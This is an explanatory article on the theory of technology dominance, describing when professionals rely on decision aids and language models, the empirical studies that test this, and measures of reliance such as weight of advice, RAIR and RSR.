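# Technological dominance in decision support: how AI output can take control of human decisions

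## What technological dominance means and where the theory came from

Technological dominance occurs when a decision aid, rather than the person using it, has primary control of a decision. A decision aid is any system that advises a person on a decision, such as a program that helps an auditor judge the risk of fraud, software that suggests a treatment to a doctor, or a language model that a manager asks about a loan application. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, scholars of accounting information systems, proposed the theory of technology dominance (TTD) in 1998 to explain when professionals rely on decision aids and how that reliance affects their decisions and skills.

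A doctor might read a patient's details, reach her own conclusion, and then consult a system that doesn't list that conclusion among its options. She picks one of the listed options instead, although the decision is still formally hers. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) reports this pattern from a 2014 study of physicians by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. The doctors gave up a correct answer in 5.2% of all cases, though the more experienced ones were less prone to it.

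TheorizeIt's *Theory of Technology Dominance* (2011), an entry in a wiki of theories used in information systems research, gives Arnold and Sutton's definition of dominance as the state in which "the intelligent decision aid, as opposed to its user, takes primary control" of how the decision is made. Because the aid's control need only be primary, the user may still collect the data, type it in and sign the result. *The Role of Complexity Within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance* (Williams, 2020) defines a decision aid by the fact that the user makes the final decision. Dominance can occur even when the user formally has the final decision but defers to the technology, as *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2018) puts it.

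A decision can meet the definition even if it is correct. A doctor who abandons a wrong conclusion for a correct one on the list has given up as much control as the doctor who abandons a correct conclusion for a wrong one.

### The puzzle of 1998

Arnold and Sutton had in mind expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge in explicit form, often as if-then rules, and apply it to the facts of a case. In the 1980s, promoters of these systems wanted to make scarce expertise available to more people. The large accounting firms were enthusiastic because they expected the systems to cut labour costs and spread the knowledge of a few specialists through the whole firm. Within about a decade, they had almost entirely abandoned the effort. According to Sutton and colleagues, the theory was meant to explain why the systems had met with so little success and how firms might deploy them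 better.

A firm gains most from an expert system when it lets junior staff do work that used to require senior staff. But juniors have to gather and interpret the facts that go into the system, and they lack the knowledge to tell whether its advice is reasonable. Senior staff can judge the advice, but they need less help and will use the system only when the problem is hard and the system is familiar and works in a way that makes sense to them. Juniors are therefore more likely to use the system but less able to use it safely.

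This is a deduction from the theory's propositions, not a finding about why any particular firm gave up. Other explanations, such as the cost of keeping thousands of rules up to date, also fit the history. Research on decision aids slowed around the turn of the century and, as Williams notes, picked up again once cheaper computing and storage made machine learning affordable.

### Three phases and eight propositions

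Arnold and Sutton's theory has three phases, covering what makes people rely on an aid, how reliance affects decisions in the short term, and how long use affects people and professions. The table paraphrases the theory's eight propositions, and the original wording is available on TheorizeIt.

| Phase | Proposition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 1 | Among people with low to moderate experience, the less experienced rely on the aid more. |
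| Reliance | 2 | People rely on the aid more as the task gets more complex. |
| Reliance | 3 | Experienced people with a complex task rely more on an aid they know well. |
| Reliance | 4 | Experienced people with a complex task rely more on an aid whose way of working matches their own. |
| Short-term effects | 5 | When the expertise of user and aid does not match, the risk of a poor decision rises as the user's expertise falls. |
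| Short-term effects | 6 | When the expertise of user and aid matches, more reliance goes with better decisions. |
| Long-term effects | 7 | Continued use of an aid deskills auditors in the work for which they use it. |
| Long-term effects | 8 | Long and widespread use of an aid in a field slows the growth of that field's knowledge. |

Half of the propositions concern reliance, which is a precondition of dominance. Sutton and colleagues define reliance as taking a system's processes and output into account when forming one's own decision, which people can do to varying degrees. An auditor who reads the system's risk rating, compares it with her notes and shifts her own rating a little has relied on the system but remains in charge. Dominance requires reliance because a system cannot control a decision if nobody considers its output, but reliance can occur without dominance. Proposition 6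 predicts that reliance helps the expert who works with the system as with an "electronic colleague", so a researcher who counted all reliance as dominance would count this best case as a failure.

Employers partly determine whether staff use AI systems. Sutton and colleagues observed in 2018 that organisations increasingly gave staff little choice about using these systems and required them to justify any decision not to. More recent interviews suggest that audit firms are less strict. Seethamraju and Hecimovic, in *AI Use in Auditing*, interviewed fourteen people, most of them at the largest audit firms, and found that the firms did not generally make AI tools mandatory, although managers had to explain why they left a mature tool unused. The sample is small and consists largely of partners and managers, who have an interest in describing their firms' controls favourably. Rules about using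 a tool also don't determine how much weight staff give its output.

Proposition 7 refers to auditors because the theory began in auditing, but later researchers have applied it to medicine, tax, corporate finance and marketing. The long-term effects also feed back into the first phase, reliance. Sutton and colleagues argue that if juniors who work with a system never build the expertise their predecessors had, every user will eventually have little experience. Familiarity and fit then stop mattering, because these users have no other way to do the task and must rely on the system.

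The last of the eight propositions concerns whole fields rather than individuals. Arnold and Sutton reasoned that a profession's knowledge grows when many experts with different ideas argue and share what they know, and that this variety shrinks if everyone learns from the same system. This proposition is the hardest to test. Sutton and colleagues ask how anyone would know that a field's knowledge had stagnated.

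The eight propositions predict reliance, decision quality, skill and knowledge, but none mentions dominance, so researchers infer from these outcomes who had control. That inference can be wrong. When a novice makes a bad decision with a system, its advice may have overridden her judgment, or she may have entered the wrong facts and received advice that was sound only for those facts. Both cases are consistent with proposition 5, but only the first is a clear case of dominance.

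### What TTD2 added

Sutton, Arnold and their co-author Matthew Holt published the extension known as TTD2 in 2023, in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, after a working paper of April 2022. By then a number of studies had linked decision aids to worse decisions and weaker skills, but the 1998 theory explained little about the mental steps that lead to these effects, which matter to anyone who wants to build a better system. One proposal in the literature was to slow the software down so that users would think for longer, but firms that sell efficient work would be unlikely to accept this. To find out how and why dominance arises, Sutton, Arnold and Holt reviewed the papers that cited the original theory, then drew on research in psychology, medicine, neuroscience and human factors (the study of how people work with machines).

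The reliance phase is almost unchanged in the revised theory. The main change is that "cognitive congruence" replaces "cognitive fit". The old term implied that users knew the best way to solve the problem, so a system that matched their thinking would also use a good method. That assumption was unsafe because most people in the experiments were experienced but not experts. Cognitive congruence is the match between how the system reaches its answer and how the user believes an expert would. Users can be wrong about how an expert would do it and still rely on the system.

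The working paper's larger additions concern the later phases, where it adds nineteen sub-propositions to the original four propositions. Those on novices describe a user who puts her effort into operating the system instead of into the decision, checks less, attends to the surface features of a case, and ends up overestimating what she knows. Sutton and colleagues expect that a restrictive system, which forces the user through fixed steps, will make novices focus even more on surface knowledge and on finishing the task.

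For experts, the effect of a system depends heavily on its design. Sutton and colleagues expect an expert to work better with a system that keeps her involved and shows how it uses the evidence. They are wary of systems that let her hand over the task whenever she trusts the output. Handing it over may help at first, but she does so more and more often, which leads to a skill layoff, a long period in which a trained person does not exercise a skill because a system does the task. She is then in a position similar to a novice's, with the same risks.

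Some of the proposed additions are more optimistic. One is that a system can build a beginner's knowledge if its designers make it convey how the facts of a domain fit together. Another is that new techniques may themselves advance a profession's knowledge, though this is in tension with proposition 8, which remains unchanged.

According to Seethamraju and Hecimovic's summary of the published version of the theory, the effects depend on the combination of the person's expertise, the context of the decision, and the design of the system. A restrictive, opaque system may affect a novice on a repetitive task differently from a specialist on a rare one. This makes the theory more believable and harder to refute, because a null result for one combination is little evidence about the others.

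Much of the evidence for the new mechanisms comes from studies of other technologies. Research on automation bias began with systems that monitor equipment and raise alarms, and the research on memory was based on people using internet search engines. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to test whether these findings apply to interactive systems that advise professionals.

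### Neighbouring terms

Automation bias and technological dominance are better treated as separate ideas, although medical researchers often write "automation bias" where accounting researchers write "technology dominance", and Sutton and colleagues (2018) treated the two as names for the same effects. Automation bias is a person's tendency to use automated output in place of their own search for and weighing of information. Dominance is a state of a decision, and either can occur without the other. Someone with a strong bias may still overrule the system in a particular decision. Dominance can also occur without bias, as in a case study Sutton and colleagues cite of an audit firm whose reviewers wanted to go straight to the high-risk areas of a file. The software required them to sign off every minor document first, so it controlled the course of their work even though they were frustrated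 with it and not biased towards it.

In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) use dominance as a broader term that has a negative component, automation bias, and a positive one, algorithm appreciation, which is a readiness to take an algorithm's advice. This usage fits the 1998 definition, which covers both good and bad decisions.

A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice, as when a pilot responds to a false cockpit warning without reading the instruments. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when an auditor works through the software's list of controls and overlooks a weakness that is not on the list. Both are single events in which something has gone wrong, but dominance can last for months without producing either error if the system happens to be right.

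Complacency means checking a system less often than its error rate warrants, usually after a period of good performance. Unlike complacency, dominance does not depend on the error rate. A person who seldom checks a system that almost never fails may be acting sensibly, but the system may still have full control of the decision. Human factors researchers Parasuraman and Manzey regard complacency as part of automation bias, and TTD2 follows them.

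Deskilling is a decline in unaided performance caused by using a system, or the failure to acquire a skill because a system does the work. Unlike dominance, which requires the system to be present, deskilling shows when the system is absent. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied accountants whose company withdrew the software that had handled its fixed assets, and they describe deskilling as latent until such a withdrawal. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later case study, ties the loss of skill to growing reliance and complacency, which workers and managers may fail to notice. But deskilling does not follow from dominance by definition. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite one study of company-wide planning software that found no deskilling, and another in which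 workers knew less about the task but more about the system, which kept up their performance.

### From expert systems to language models

Sutton and colleagues stress that present AI serves the same purpose as the expert systems of the 1980s, to distribute scarce expertise, although it uses different techniques. Those differences matter a good deal for the theory, however.

A rule-based system could display the rules behind its advice, but a machine-learning model derives its patterns from data, and often nobody can state them in a form that a user could check. Seethamraju and Hecimovic give the example of a model that picks out unusual transactions but cannot explain why they are unusual or what the auditor should look for, even though audit standards require her to document her reasons. Proposition 4 is hard to apply to such a model, because a user cannot compare the system's reasoning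 with an expert's if she cannot see it. Opacity can also reduce dominance, because a professional who distrusts an opaque aid may ignore it. Williams analysed more than 4,900 transactions at an organisation that used such aids and found that people relied less on those with a more complex hidden component.

Language models complicate this because they produce reasons on request, in fluent prose. These explanations read like an expert's thinking, and a user can judge them congruent with her own, but they need not correspond to the computation that produced the answer. An opaque system can therefore gain the reliance that TTD ties to congruence.

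Language models also differ from expert systems in their general scope. An expert system covered one domain, so a firm could check in advance whether the system's expertise matched that of its staff. A language model's expertise may far exceed its user's on one question and fall short on the next, though its tone is equally confident on both, so the user can move between the conditions of propositions 5 and 6 within a single conversation. However, a chat window is much less restrictive than the audit software of the 2000s. Users decide what to ask and can argue with the reply, which should weaken at least one of the mechanisms in TTD2, but they may not use that freedom. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that systems meant to support a decision often automate it unintentionally, because they replace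 the person's own analysis and leave them as a passive supervisor.

The most difficult problem for the theory is that a machine-learning model can be more accurate at a given task than any of its users. Designers of expert systems aimed to reproduce a human expert, so the best case in TTD is a partnership of equals. But a user who always defers to a more accurate model will, on average, decide better than one who insists on her own view, and users' corrections may do more harm than good. Dominance then improves decisions in the short term, so the case against it has to rest on the errors that users could have caught but no longer look for, and on how well they can work without the system.

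## When people rely on a decision aid

An aid can take control of a decision only if the user gives its output some weight, so Arnold and Sutton began with what leads people to do that. Sutton and colleagues write the answer as a function of four factors:

reliance = f(task expertise, task complexity, familiarity with the aid, cognitive congruence)

The theory specifies only the direction of each factor's effect and which users the factor applies to, not a formula or weights for f.

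| Factor | Meaning | Effect on reliance | Users to whom it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task expertise | How well a person can do the task, and how far she has formed her own strategies for it | More expertise, less reliance | People with low to moderate experience |
| Task complexity | How heavily the task taxes the person's mental abilities | More complexity, more reliance | People with moderate to high experience |
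| Familiarity | How comfortable the person is with the aid, through training or earlier use of it or a similar one | More familiarity, more reliance | People with moderate to high experience and a complex task |
| Cognitive congruence | How closely the aid's way of reaching an answer matches the way the user thinks an expert would | More congruence, more reliance | People with moderate to high experience, a complex task and a familiar aid |

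The reasoning behind the table is about mental effort. As Williams explains it, a novice gains nothing by rejecting advice she cannot improve on. An experienced person already has a method and uses the aid only when it saves her effort. A hard task increases the effort the aid could save, while familiarity and congruence make the aid easier to use.

TTD2 tightened two of the conditions. In the 1998 version, complexity applied to everyone, but it now applies only to people with at least moderate experience. Congruence now also requires familiarity, which makes sense because users can hardly judge an aid's decision process before using it.

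"Cognitive congruence" replaced the earlier idea of "cognitive fit," which Iris Vessey developed in 1991 to explain why tables suit some problems and graphs suit others. For Vessey, an aid fits when it uses the best method for the problem. Experiments with non-expert participants could not establish this kind of fit. Al-Natour and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2008 by asking users how similar the aid's process and results seemed to their own. Sutton and colleagues took the same approach, so a designer can raise congruence without improving the aid's method.

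### One system, two auditors

Suppose an audit firm has a system that estimates what share of a client's unpaid invoices the client will never collect. A first-year auditor and an auditor with fifteen years' experience both use it.

The first client is a wholesaler with hundreds of small customers and a stable payment record. The system estimates a loss of 6%. The junior has no estimate of his own, so he adopts the system's. The senior works out 3% from past losses in a few minutes and gives the system little weight because it saves her almost no time.

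The next client exports machinery to countries whose currencies are falling. The junior adopts the system's estimate again, for the same reason as before. The senior now finds the task hard. She moves her estimate towards the system's figure if she has used the system for two years and it sorts the invoices by age and by each country's payment record, as she thinks a credit specialist would. She keeps her own estimate if the firm installed the system last week or if it works from data that she thinks no specialist would consult.

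The junior relies heavily on the system throughout, while the senior's reliance changes from case to case. The model predicts how much weight people give the aid's output, and its four factors do not include the aid's accuracy, so the example would be the same whether or not the system's estimate is right.

### Testing all four factors together

A full experiment on all four factors needs sixteen combinations, even with only two levels of each, and some combinations require experienced professionals, who are hard to recruit. According to Sutton and colleagues, only Hampton (2005), in *Determinants of reliance*, had tested all four factors in one experiment. Hampton measured experience by the number of evaluations participants had worked through, and familiarity by a questionnaire about their comfort with the aid.

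The results strongly supported every factor except familiarity. All the participants rated their familiarity as high, which left no variation to analyse, and Goddard and colleagues had the same problem with their physicians. Williams cites Hampton's familiarity result as a failure to find a significant effect, but without that variation the study could not test for one.

Williams instead studied decisions that bank staff had made on the job at a large multinational financial firm. The firm uses a decision aid to rate the credit risk of business clients. Staff enter a client's financial statements, and the aid selects one of its internal models, calculates the probability that the client will default within twelve months and converts it to a rating on a 27-point scale. Staff then accept the rating or start a process to override it.

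The firm's records for June to August 2019 contained 129,614 ratings. Williams excluded 100,619 of them because the system had generated them without a user's choice or staff had rated the client by hand. He then selected 250 users at random from more than 1,300. This sample contained 4,940 decisions, of which users had rejected 512, or 10.4%.

Sutton and colleagues misdescribe Williams's dissertation as an examination of over 100,000 assessments that strongly supports every part of the reliance model. Williams analyzed 4,940 ratings, and the larger figure is close to the number he excluded. Familiarity and cognitive fit had no significant effect in his main analysis. Experience did, but more senior staff accepted the aid's rating more often, by about one percentage point for each step on a five-level scale of job titles. Williams calls this inconsistent with the theory, although his abstract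 presents the study as support for it.

The complexity result also fails to support the original theory. Williams counted the variables, factors and connections in each internal model, rather than measuring the complexity of the task, and found that people were slightly less likely to accept a rating from a more complex model. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the aid's complexity could stand in for the task's. In that case, the finding contradicts the theory, which predicts that people rely more on an aid when the task is complex. Otherwise, Williams has found a possible fifth factor but has not tested the original one.

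None of this refutes the theory either. Proposition 1 concerns people with low to moderate experience, so it does not rule out heavy reliance by senior bankers on difficult cases. A job title also reflects both authority and skill. Williams measured familiarity by how often a person had used the aid, and fit by the number of days on which that person had used the same internal model. The two measures had a correlation of 0.92, so the analysis could barely separate them, and Williams admits he would have hesitated to draw conclusions from his measure of fit.

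The negative effect of complexity also depends on how the data are analyzed. It is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. In another version of the analysis, which Williams reports in an appendix, it disappears and cognitive fit becomes significant. In a third version, whose calculations did not reach a stable solution, the main coefficient for complexity is positive. The study is a valuable record of professionals' decisions about real clients, but its evidence on the four factors is weak.

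### Professionals who ignore the aid

In *Technology dominance in complex decision making* (2010), Jensen, Lowry and colleagues tested the theory on lie detection, a task at which people are often overconfident. Students, as novices, and law-enforcement officers, as professionals, watched recordings of high-stakes interviews and judged who was deceiving the interviewer. A decision aid gave its own assessment and could explain it.

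Both groups judged more accurately with the aid, and the novices relied on it more than the professionals did, as proposition 1 predicts. Based on the theory, Jensen and colleagues also expected professionals to interact with the system differently from novices and to benefit more from it. But they found no significant difference in how the groups interacted with the system, and the professionals did not benefit more.

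Both groups also frequently discounted the aid's advice, especially when it contradicted them, and in many of these cases the professionals did not open its explanation. This is a problem for the model's account of congruence, in which an experienced user is supposed to compare the aid's reasoning with an expert's and rely on the aid if the two match. Sutton and colleagues point out that the professionals showed no sign of seeking the information they needed to make this comparison.

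The choice of task may explain part of the result. Police experience does not necessarily make someone good at spotting lies, and Jensen and colleagues list the assessor's own mistaken beliefs among the reasons the task is hard. Some of the professionals may have had the confidence of experts without the accuracy. If so, the study was not a true test of experts using the aid, and the failed prediction about benefits is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems.

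A follow-up experiment suggests that taking part in the aid's work makes people more willing to accept its advice. Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins (2011), in *Effects of Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-Aided Credibility Assessment*, compared automatic analysis of a speaker's language with a procedure that asked users to report cues they had noticed. The automatic analysis improved both the aid's recommendations and the users' accuracy. Reporting cues improved neither, but people who did so accepted the aid's recommendations more readily. Williams describes a similar result from a 1998 experiment by Whitecotton and colleagues with 112 participants. People relied more on an aid when they had chosen the information it used, even if the researchers' selection was better.

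In *The effect of individual and task characteristics on decision aid reliance*, Parkes (2017) gave 65 novices and 65 experienced insolvency practitioners a decision aid and two tasks of different complexity. Parkes distinguished complexity, an objective property of the task, from difficulty, which is how hard a person finds it, and concluded that difficulty ultimately affects reliance. TTD2 defines complexity by the strain on the decision-maker, which is close to Parkes's "difficulty". By that definition, expertise and complexity overlap, since expertise is one reason a person finds a task easy. A researcher who varies only the number of facts in a case may miss the effect that the theory predicts.

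### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have studied the same behaviour under different names. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid or discount an algorithm's advice, and Sutton and colleagues credit Dietvorst and colleagues with coining the term in 2015. The opposite tendency is called algorithm appreciation, a term from a 2019 paper by Logg and colleagues. Sutton and colleagues place the two at opposite ends of a scale from no reliance to full reliance, and regard much of this work as a rediscovery of results from the 1980s and 1990s.

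Logg and colleagues ran seven experiments and found that people generally gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person, whether the question was objective or a matter of taste. Experienced professionals were the exception, as one would expect from proposition 1, although here the difference appeared among people choosing between sources of advice. The researchers also asked academics to predict the results, and over 85% wrongly expected aversion to algorithms.

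The research on aversion fits the theory less well on familiarity. Technology dominance researchers expect experienced users to rely more on an aid they know. But *A closer look at how experience, task domain, and self-confidence influence reliance* summarises earlier work as showing that experience with a forecasting algorithm reduces reliance on it. Filiz and colleagues found the reverse in 2021. Their participants predicted whether share prices would rise or fall, with help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Over repeated trials, participants learned that the algorithm outperformed them and quickly adopted it.

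These results are compatible if reliance depends on the performance people see. Someone who watches an aid make mistakes may abandon it, even if it performs better than she does, while someone who can compare its results with her own over many trials may come to prefer it. TTD's definition of familiarity covers comfort with the aid but not how well it has performed. Williams's count of past uses also omits performance, so fifty good experiences and fifty bad ones give the same score. Telling people about an aid's record does not necessarily make them rely on it more. Williams cites a 2001 experiment with 91 participants, in which Kaplan and colleagues found that people relied more on an aid when they did not know how accurate it was.

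*Lessons From The Literature On The Theory Of Technology Dominance* proposes adding initial trust, confidence, trust built up through use, and explanation to the theory's four existing factors. These additions make the model more realistic but harder to test. Researchers have struggled to vary four factors in one experiment, and eight factors at two levels each would require 256 combinations.

Experiments on aversion and appreciation often test whether people prefer an algorithm or a human adviser, whereas TTD assumes that a professional firm has already supplied the system and that no human alternative is available. A preference for human advice may therefore have little effect on an auditor whose only adviser is the software. Being able to adjust its output may matter more to her, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found that aversion faded when people could change an algorithm's output,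 even within narrow limits.

### Advice that threatens a professional's self-regard

Experienced people may also reject advice for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on how auditors react when their profession starts to prize skills they lack. The participants were highly experienced auditors, recruited through several large Dutch firms, who answered on paper and in person (Moone, 2026, *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*).

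The auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem-solving near the top and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. The researchers then asked some to write about their strongest skills and others about their weakest, which were often digital. In what seemed to be a separate exercise, the auditors assessed a discount rate that a client's management had used to value an asset. The rate was aggressive, meaning it favoured management's preferred valuation. A valuation specialist warned of this in every version of the case, and the versions differed only in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

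Auditors who had just written about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's warning when it relied more on AI. They also rated the specialist as less competent and the advice as poorer, although the specialist's conclusion was the same. The effect disappeared among auditors who had written about their strengths. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their journey to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than this group did.

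Peecher and colleagues interpret the rejection as self-protection. An auditor who feels that AI is making her expertise obsolete can protect her self-esteem by deciding that its advice is poor. In the experiment, auditors who discounted the warning were more willing to accept management's aggressive figure.

The finding complicates the model's account of expertise. In TTD, experienced people rely less on the aid because they have their own methods, so their reluctance is partly a safeguard. In the experiments, a few minutes of writing changed how much weight auditors gave the advice, even though their knowledge did not differ by the topic they were assigned. But the advice was always sound, and it came from a human specialist who had used AI, not from a system the auditors operated themselves. The experiments therefore cannot show whether auditors who feel secure would also accept bad AI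 advice more readily. If they would, the exercise that reduces under-reliance could also increase over-reliance.

### Language models

No experiment appears to have varied all four factors with a language model yet, but recent work bears on congruence. In *On humans and AI*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026) studied how people and AI models handle a financial reporting dilemma. People followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation. Without one, they seemed to discount the advice and sometimes moved against it.

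This result differs from that of the lie-detection experiment, in which professionals often left explanations unopened. The reason may be that the earlier aid required an extra step to see its explanation, whereas a language model can put its reasons next to its advice, where they are hard to avoid. The result fits the prediction about congruence, since people can compare the reasons with what they would expect from an expert. However, participants also judged the models' arguments more persuasive than those of humans, and a persuasive explanation could raise reliance even in someone who doesn't know how an expert would approach the problem.

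Familiarity will be difficult to test with chatbots. Many professionals already use them every day and would probably rate their familiarity as high, as Hampton's participants did, but that comfort may come from using them for other tasks. By TTD's definition, a lawyer who has drafted hundreds of emails with a language model is already familiar with it when she first asks it about merger law, even though she has never seen how well it answers such questions.

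### When the employer requires the system

The senior auditor in the example could ignore the system whenever it saved her no effort. If her firm makes the system compulsory, she no longer decides whether to use it (adoption), but Sutton and colleagues argue that the model still applies to how much weight she gives its output.

When use of the system is mandatory, experience and congruence no longer determine whether a person opens it, only how she treats the result. Everyone has to practise, so differences in familiarity shrink and explain less of the variation in reliance. If staff must also justify each departure from the system's advice, rejecting it takes more effort than accepting it. A senior auditor who would have ignored the system on an easy case may then accept a figure close to her own to avoid the paperwork.

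Making a decision aid compulsory can also hide people's reluctance to use it. Williams reports an experiment by Mălăescu and Sutton (2015), with 109 participants, in which a highly restrictive system made less experienced people keener to use it again and experienced people less keen. When use is compulsory, usage figures don't show this difference.

Staff can avoid an aid without rejecting its advice, as they did at the bank Williams studied. An authorised procedure let them bypass the internal models and rate a client on their own judgment. They used it 10,904 times in the period studied, more often than any single model and in over a third of the roughly 30,000 ratings that involved a person. Williams left these cases out of the analysis, so the 10.4% rejection rate covers only staff who had let the aid give a recommendation. Staff may have had practical reasons for some of these bypasses,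 such as an unusual client, but Williams argues that each one could count as a rejection.

He recommended that the bank require a model's rating for every client and let staff override it afterwards. This would give the bank a fuller record of when staff disagreed with its models. Every employee would also see the model's rating before settling on their own, including those who had previously judged clients without it.

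## Measuring how far AI output determines a decision

A banker in Williams's study who accepted the system's credit rating might have changed her mind to match it or might already have agreed with it. The bank's records don't show which, because they contain no ratings that staff made before seeing the system's. An acceptance rate of about 90% could therefore mean that the system decided nearly every case or that it changed hardly any.

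Researchers get round this by having participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then keep or change their answer. The design comes from psychological research on human advisers, which calls the person who decides the "judge". Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that the first answer also matters ethically. Without it, nobody can tell whether the AI's advice led a person to abandon a correct answer or she would have been wrong anyway.

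The design is now close to standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used it. One obvious weakness is that people sometimes change an answer just because they get a second look at the question. Only a comparison group that answers twice without advice can show how often that happens.

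### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their own estimate toward the system's. Suppose an auditor estimates that 40 of a client's customers will fail to pay, sees the system's estimate of 80, and settles on 70. Her weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, or three quarters of the way to the system's figure. A weight of 0 means she kept her estimate, and 1 means she adopted the system's. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) traces the measure to Harvey and Fischer in 1997 and its further definition to Yaniv in 2004.

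The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives extreme values when the two are close. If the advice had been 41 and the auditor had ended on 43, her weight would be 3. The weight can also be negative. An auditor who reacts to the advice of 80 by dropping from 40 to 30 has a weight of −0.25. Campagner and colleagues print the formula with absolute values, which would change this to +0.25, as if she had moved towards the advice.

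A group's average weight can also hide differences between people. The mean can be 0.5 because everyone moved halfway to the system's estimate, or because half the people copied it and the other half ignored it. In the second case, the system completely controlled half the decisions. The weight also doesn't measure whether the move made the estimate better or worse.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

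Many decisions, such as whether to diagnose melanoma, have no halfway point. For these, Schemmer and colleagues sort each case by whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer were right, which gives eight patterns.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the person did | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched to correct advice | RAIR, success |
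| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected correct advice | RAIR, failure |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Held firm against wrong advice | RSR, success |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a correct answer | RSR, failure |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a shared correct answer | Neither |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Left a shared correct answer | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Stayed wrong | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Found the correct answer anyway | Neither |

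Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people switch to the right answer when they are initially wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people keep their initial answer when it is right and the AI is wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Campagner and colleagues credit the measures to a 2022 paper by Schemmer's group, and the 2023 paper explains the reasoning behind them.

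Schemmer and colleagues leave out the last four patterns because nobody can observe reliance when the advice matches what the person already thought. This is sensible, but it means that neither rate includes some cases in which the system takes control of the decision. On a question with five options, for example, a doctor and a system can choose different wrong answers, and the doctor may then switch to the system's.

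RSR also covers only part of over-reliance. It counts cases where people gave up a correct answer, but not cases where their first answer was also wrong and they could have caught the AI's error with more effort.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations were associated with a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations and a lower RSR than no explanation. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment with 126 participants, explanations shown alongside confidence scores were associated with a lower RAIR and a higher RSR. Opposite changes like these may mean only that people became more willing, or less willing, to switch their answers in general.

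### When assistance helps

The two rates do not determine whether people decide better with the system. That also depends on how often each side is right when the other is wrong. Assume that people keep a correct answer the AI shares, and stay wrong when both are wrong. Then:

accuracy alone = P(both right) + P(only person right)

accuracy with AI = P(both right) + P(only AI right) × RAIR + P(only person right) × RSR

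Subtracting the first line from the second gives the condition under which assistance helps:

P(only AI right) × RAIR > P(only person right) × (1 − RSR)

The left side is the share of cases in which the advice corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which it causes one. The table applies this to 100 cases with two systems, and the person has a RAIR of 0.65 and an RSR of 0.40 with both.

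| | More accurate AI | Less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 45 |
| Only AI right | 22 | 10 |
| Only person right | 10 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 20 |
| Person alone | 70 | 70 |
| AI alone | 82 | 55 |
| Errors corrected by advice | 14.3 | 6.5 |
| Errors caused by advice | 6 | 15 |
| Person with AI | 78.3 | 61.5 |

A person who reacts to both systems' advice in the same way gains 8.3 points with one and loses 8.5 with the other. A hospital that measured its doctors' RAIR and RSR with one model could not assume that they would still benefit after the supplier replaced that model with a weaker one.

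This person is also poor at telling good advice from bad. She switches to the AI's answer in 65% of the cases where only the AI is right and in 60% of those where only she is right, so her RAIR is 0.65 and her RSR is 0.40. These add up to 1.05, while the rates of someone who switches at random, however often, add up to 1. When the person and the AI are equally accurate, the break-even condition reduces to RAIR + RSR > 1, so she would gain almost nothing from a system only as accurate as she is. Nearly all of her gain with the first system comes from its being right more often than she is.

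### Forty-six physicians and a system that cites its sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) provides these quantities for specialists and a language model. The researchers recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Most were experienced, and 20 had practised for at least ten years after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 pairs of first and final answers.

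The system, called CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, Llama-4 Scout, which answers from them and cites the ones it used. Physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage contained enough information to support it, and kept or revised their own answer. The researchers did not tell participants that some of CORA's answers were wrong, and they hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation would not sway the ratings.

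The physicians' mean accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones.

The physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right, a RAIR of 64.3%. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where only they were right, an RSR of 64.6%, and switched in the other 17 (35%). They were therefore much better than the person in the worked example at telling good advice from bad. Assistance easily passed the break-even test, since it corrected 110 errors and caused 17.

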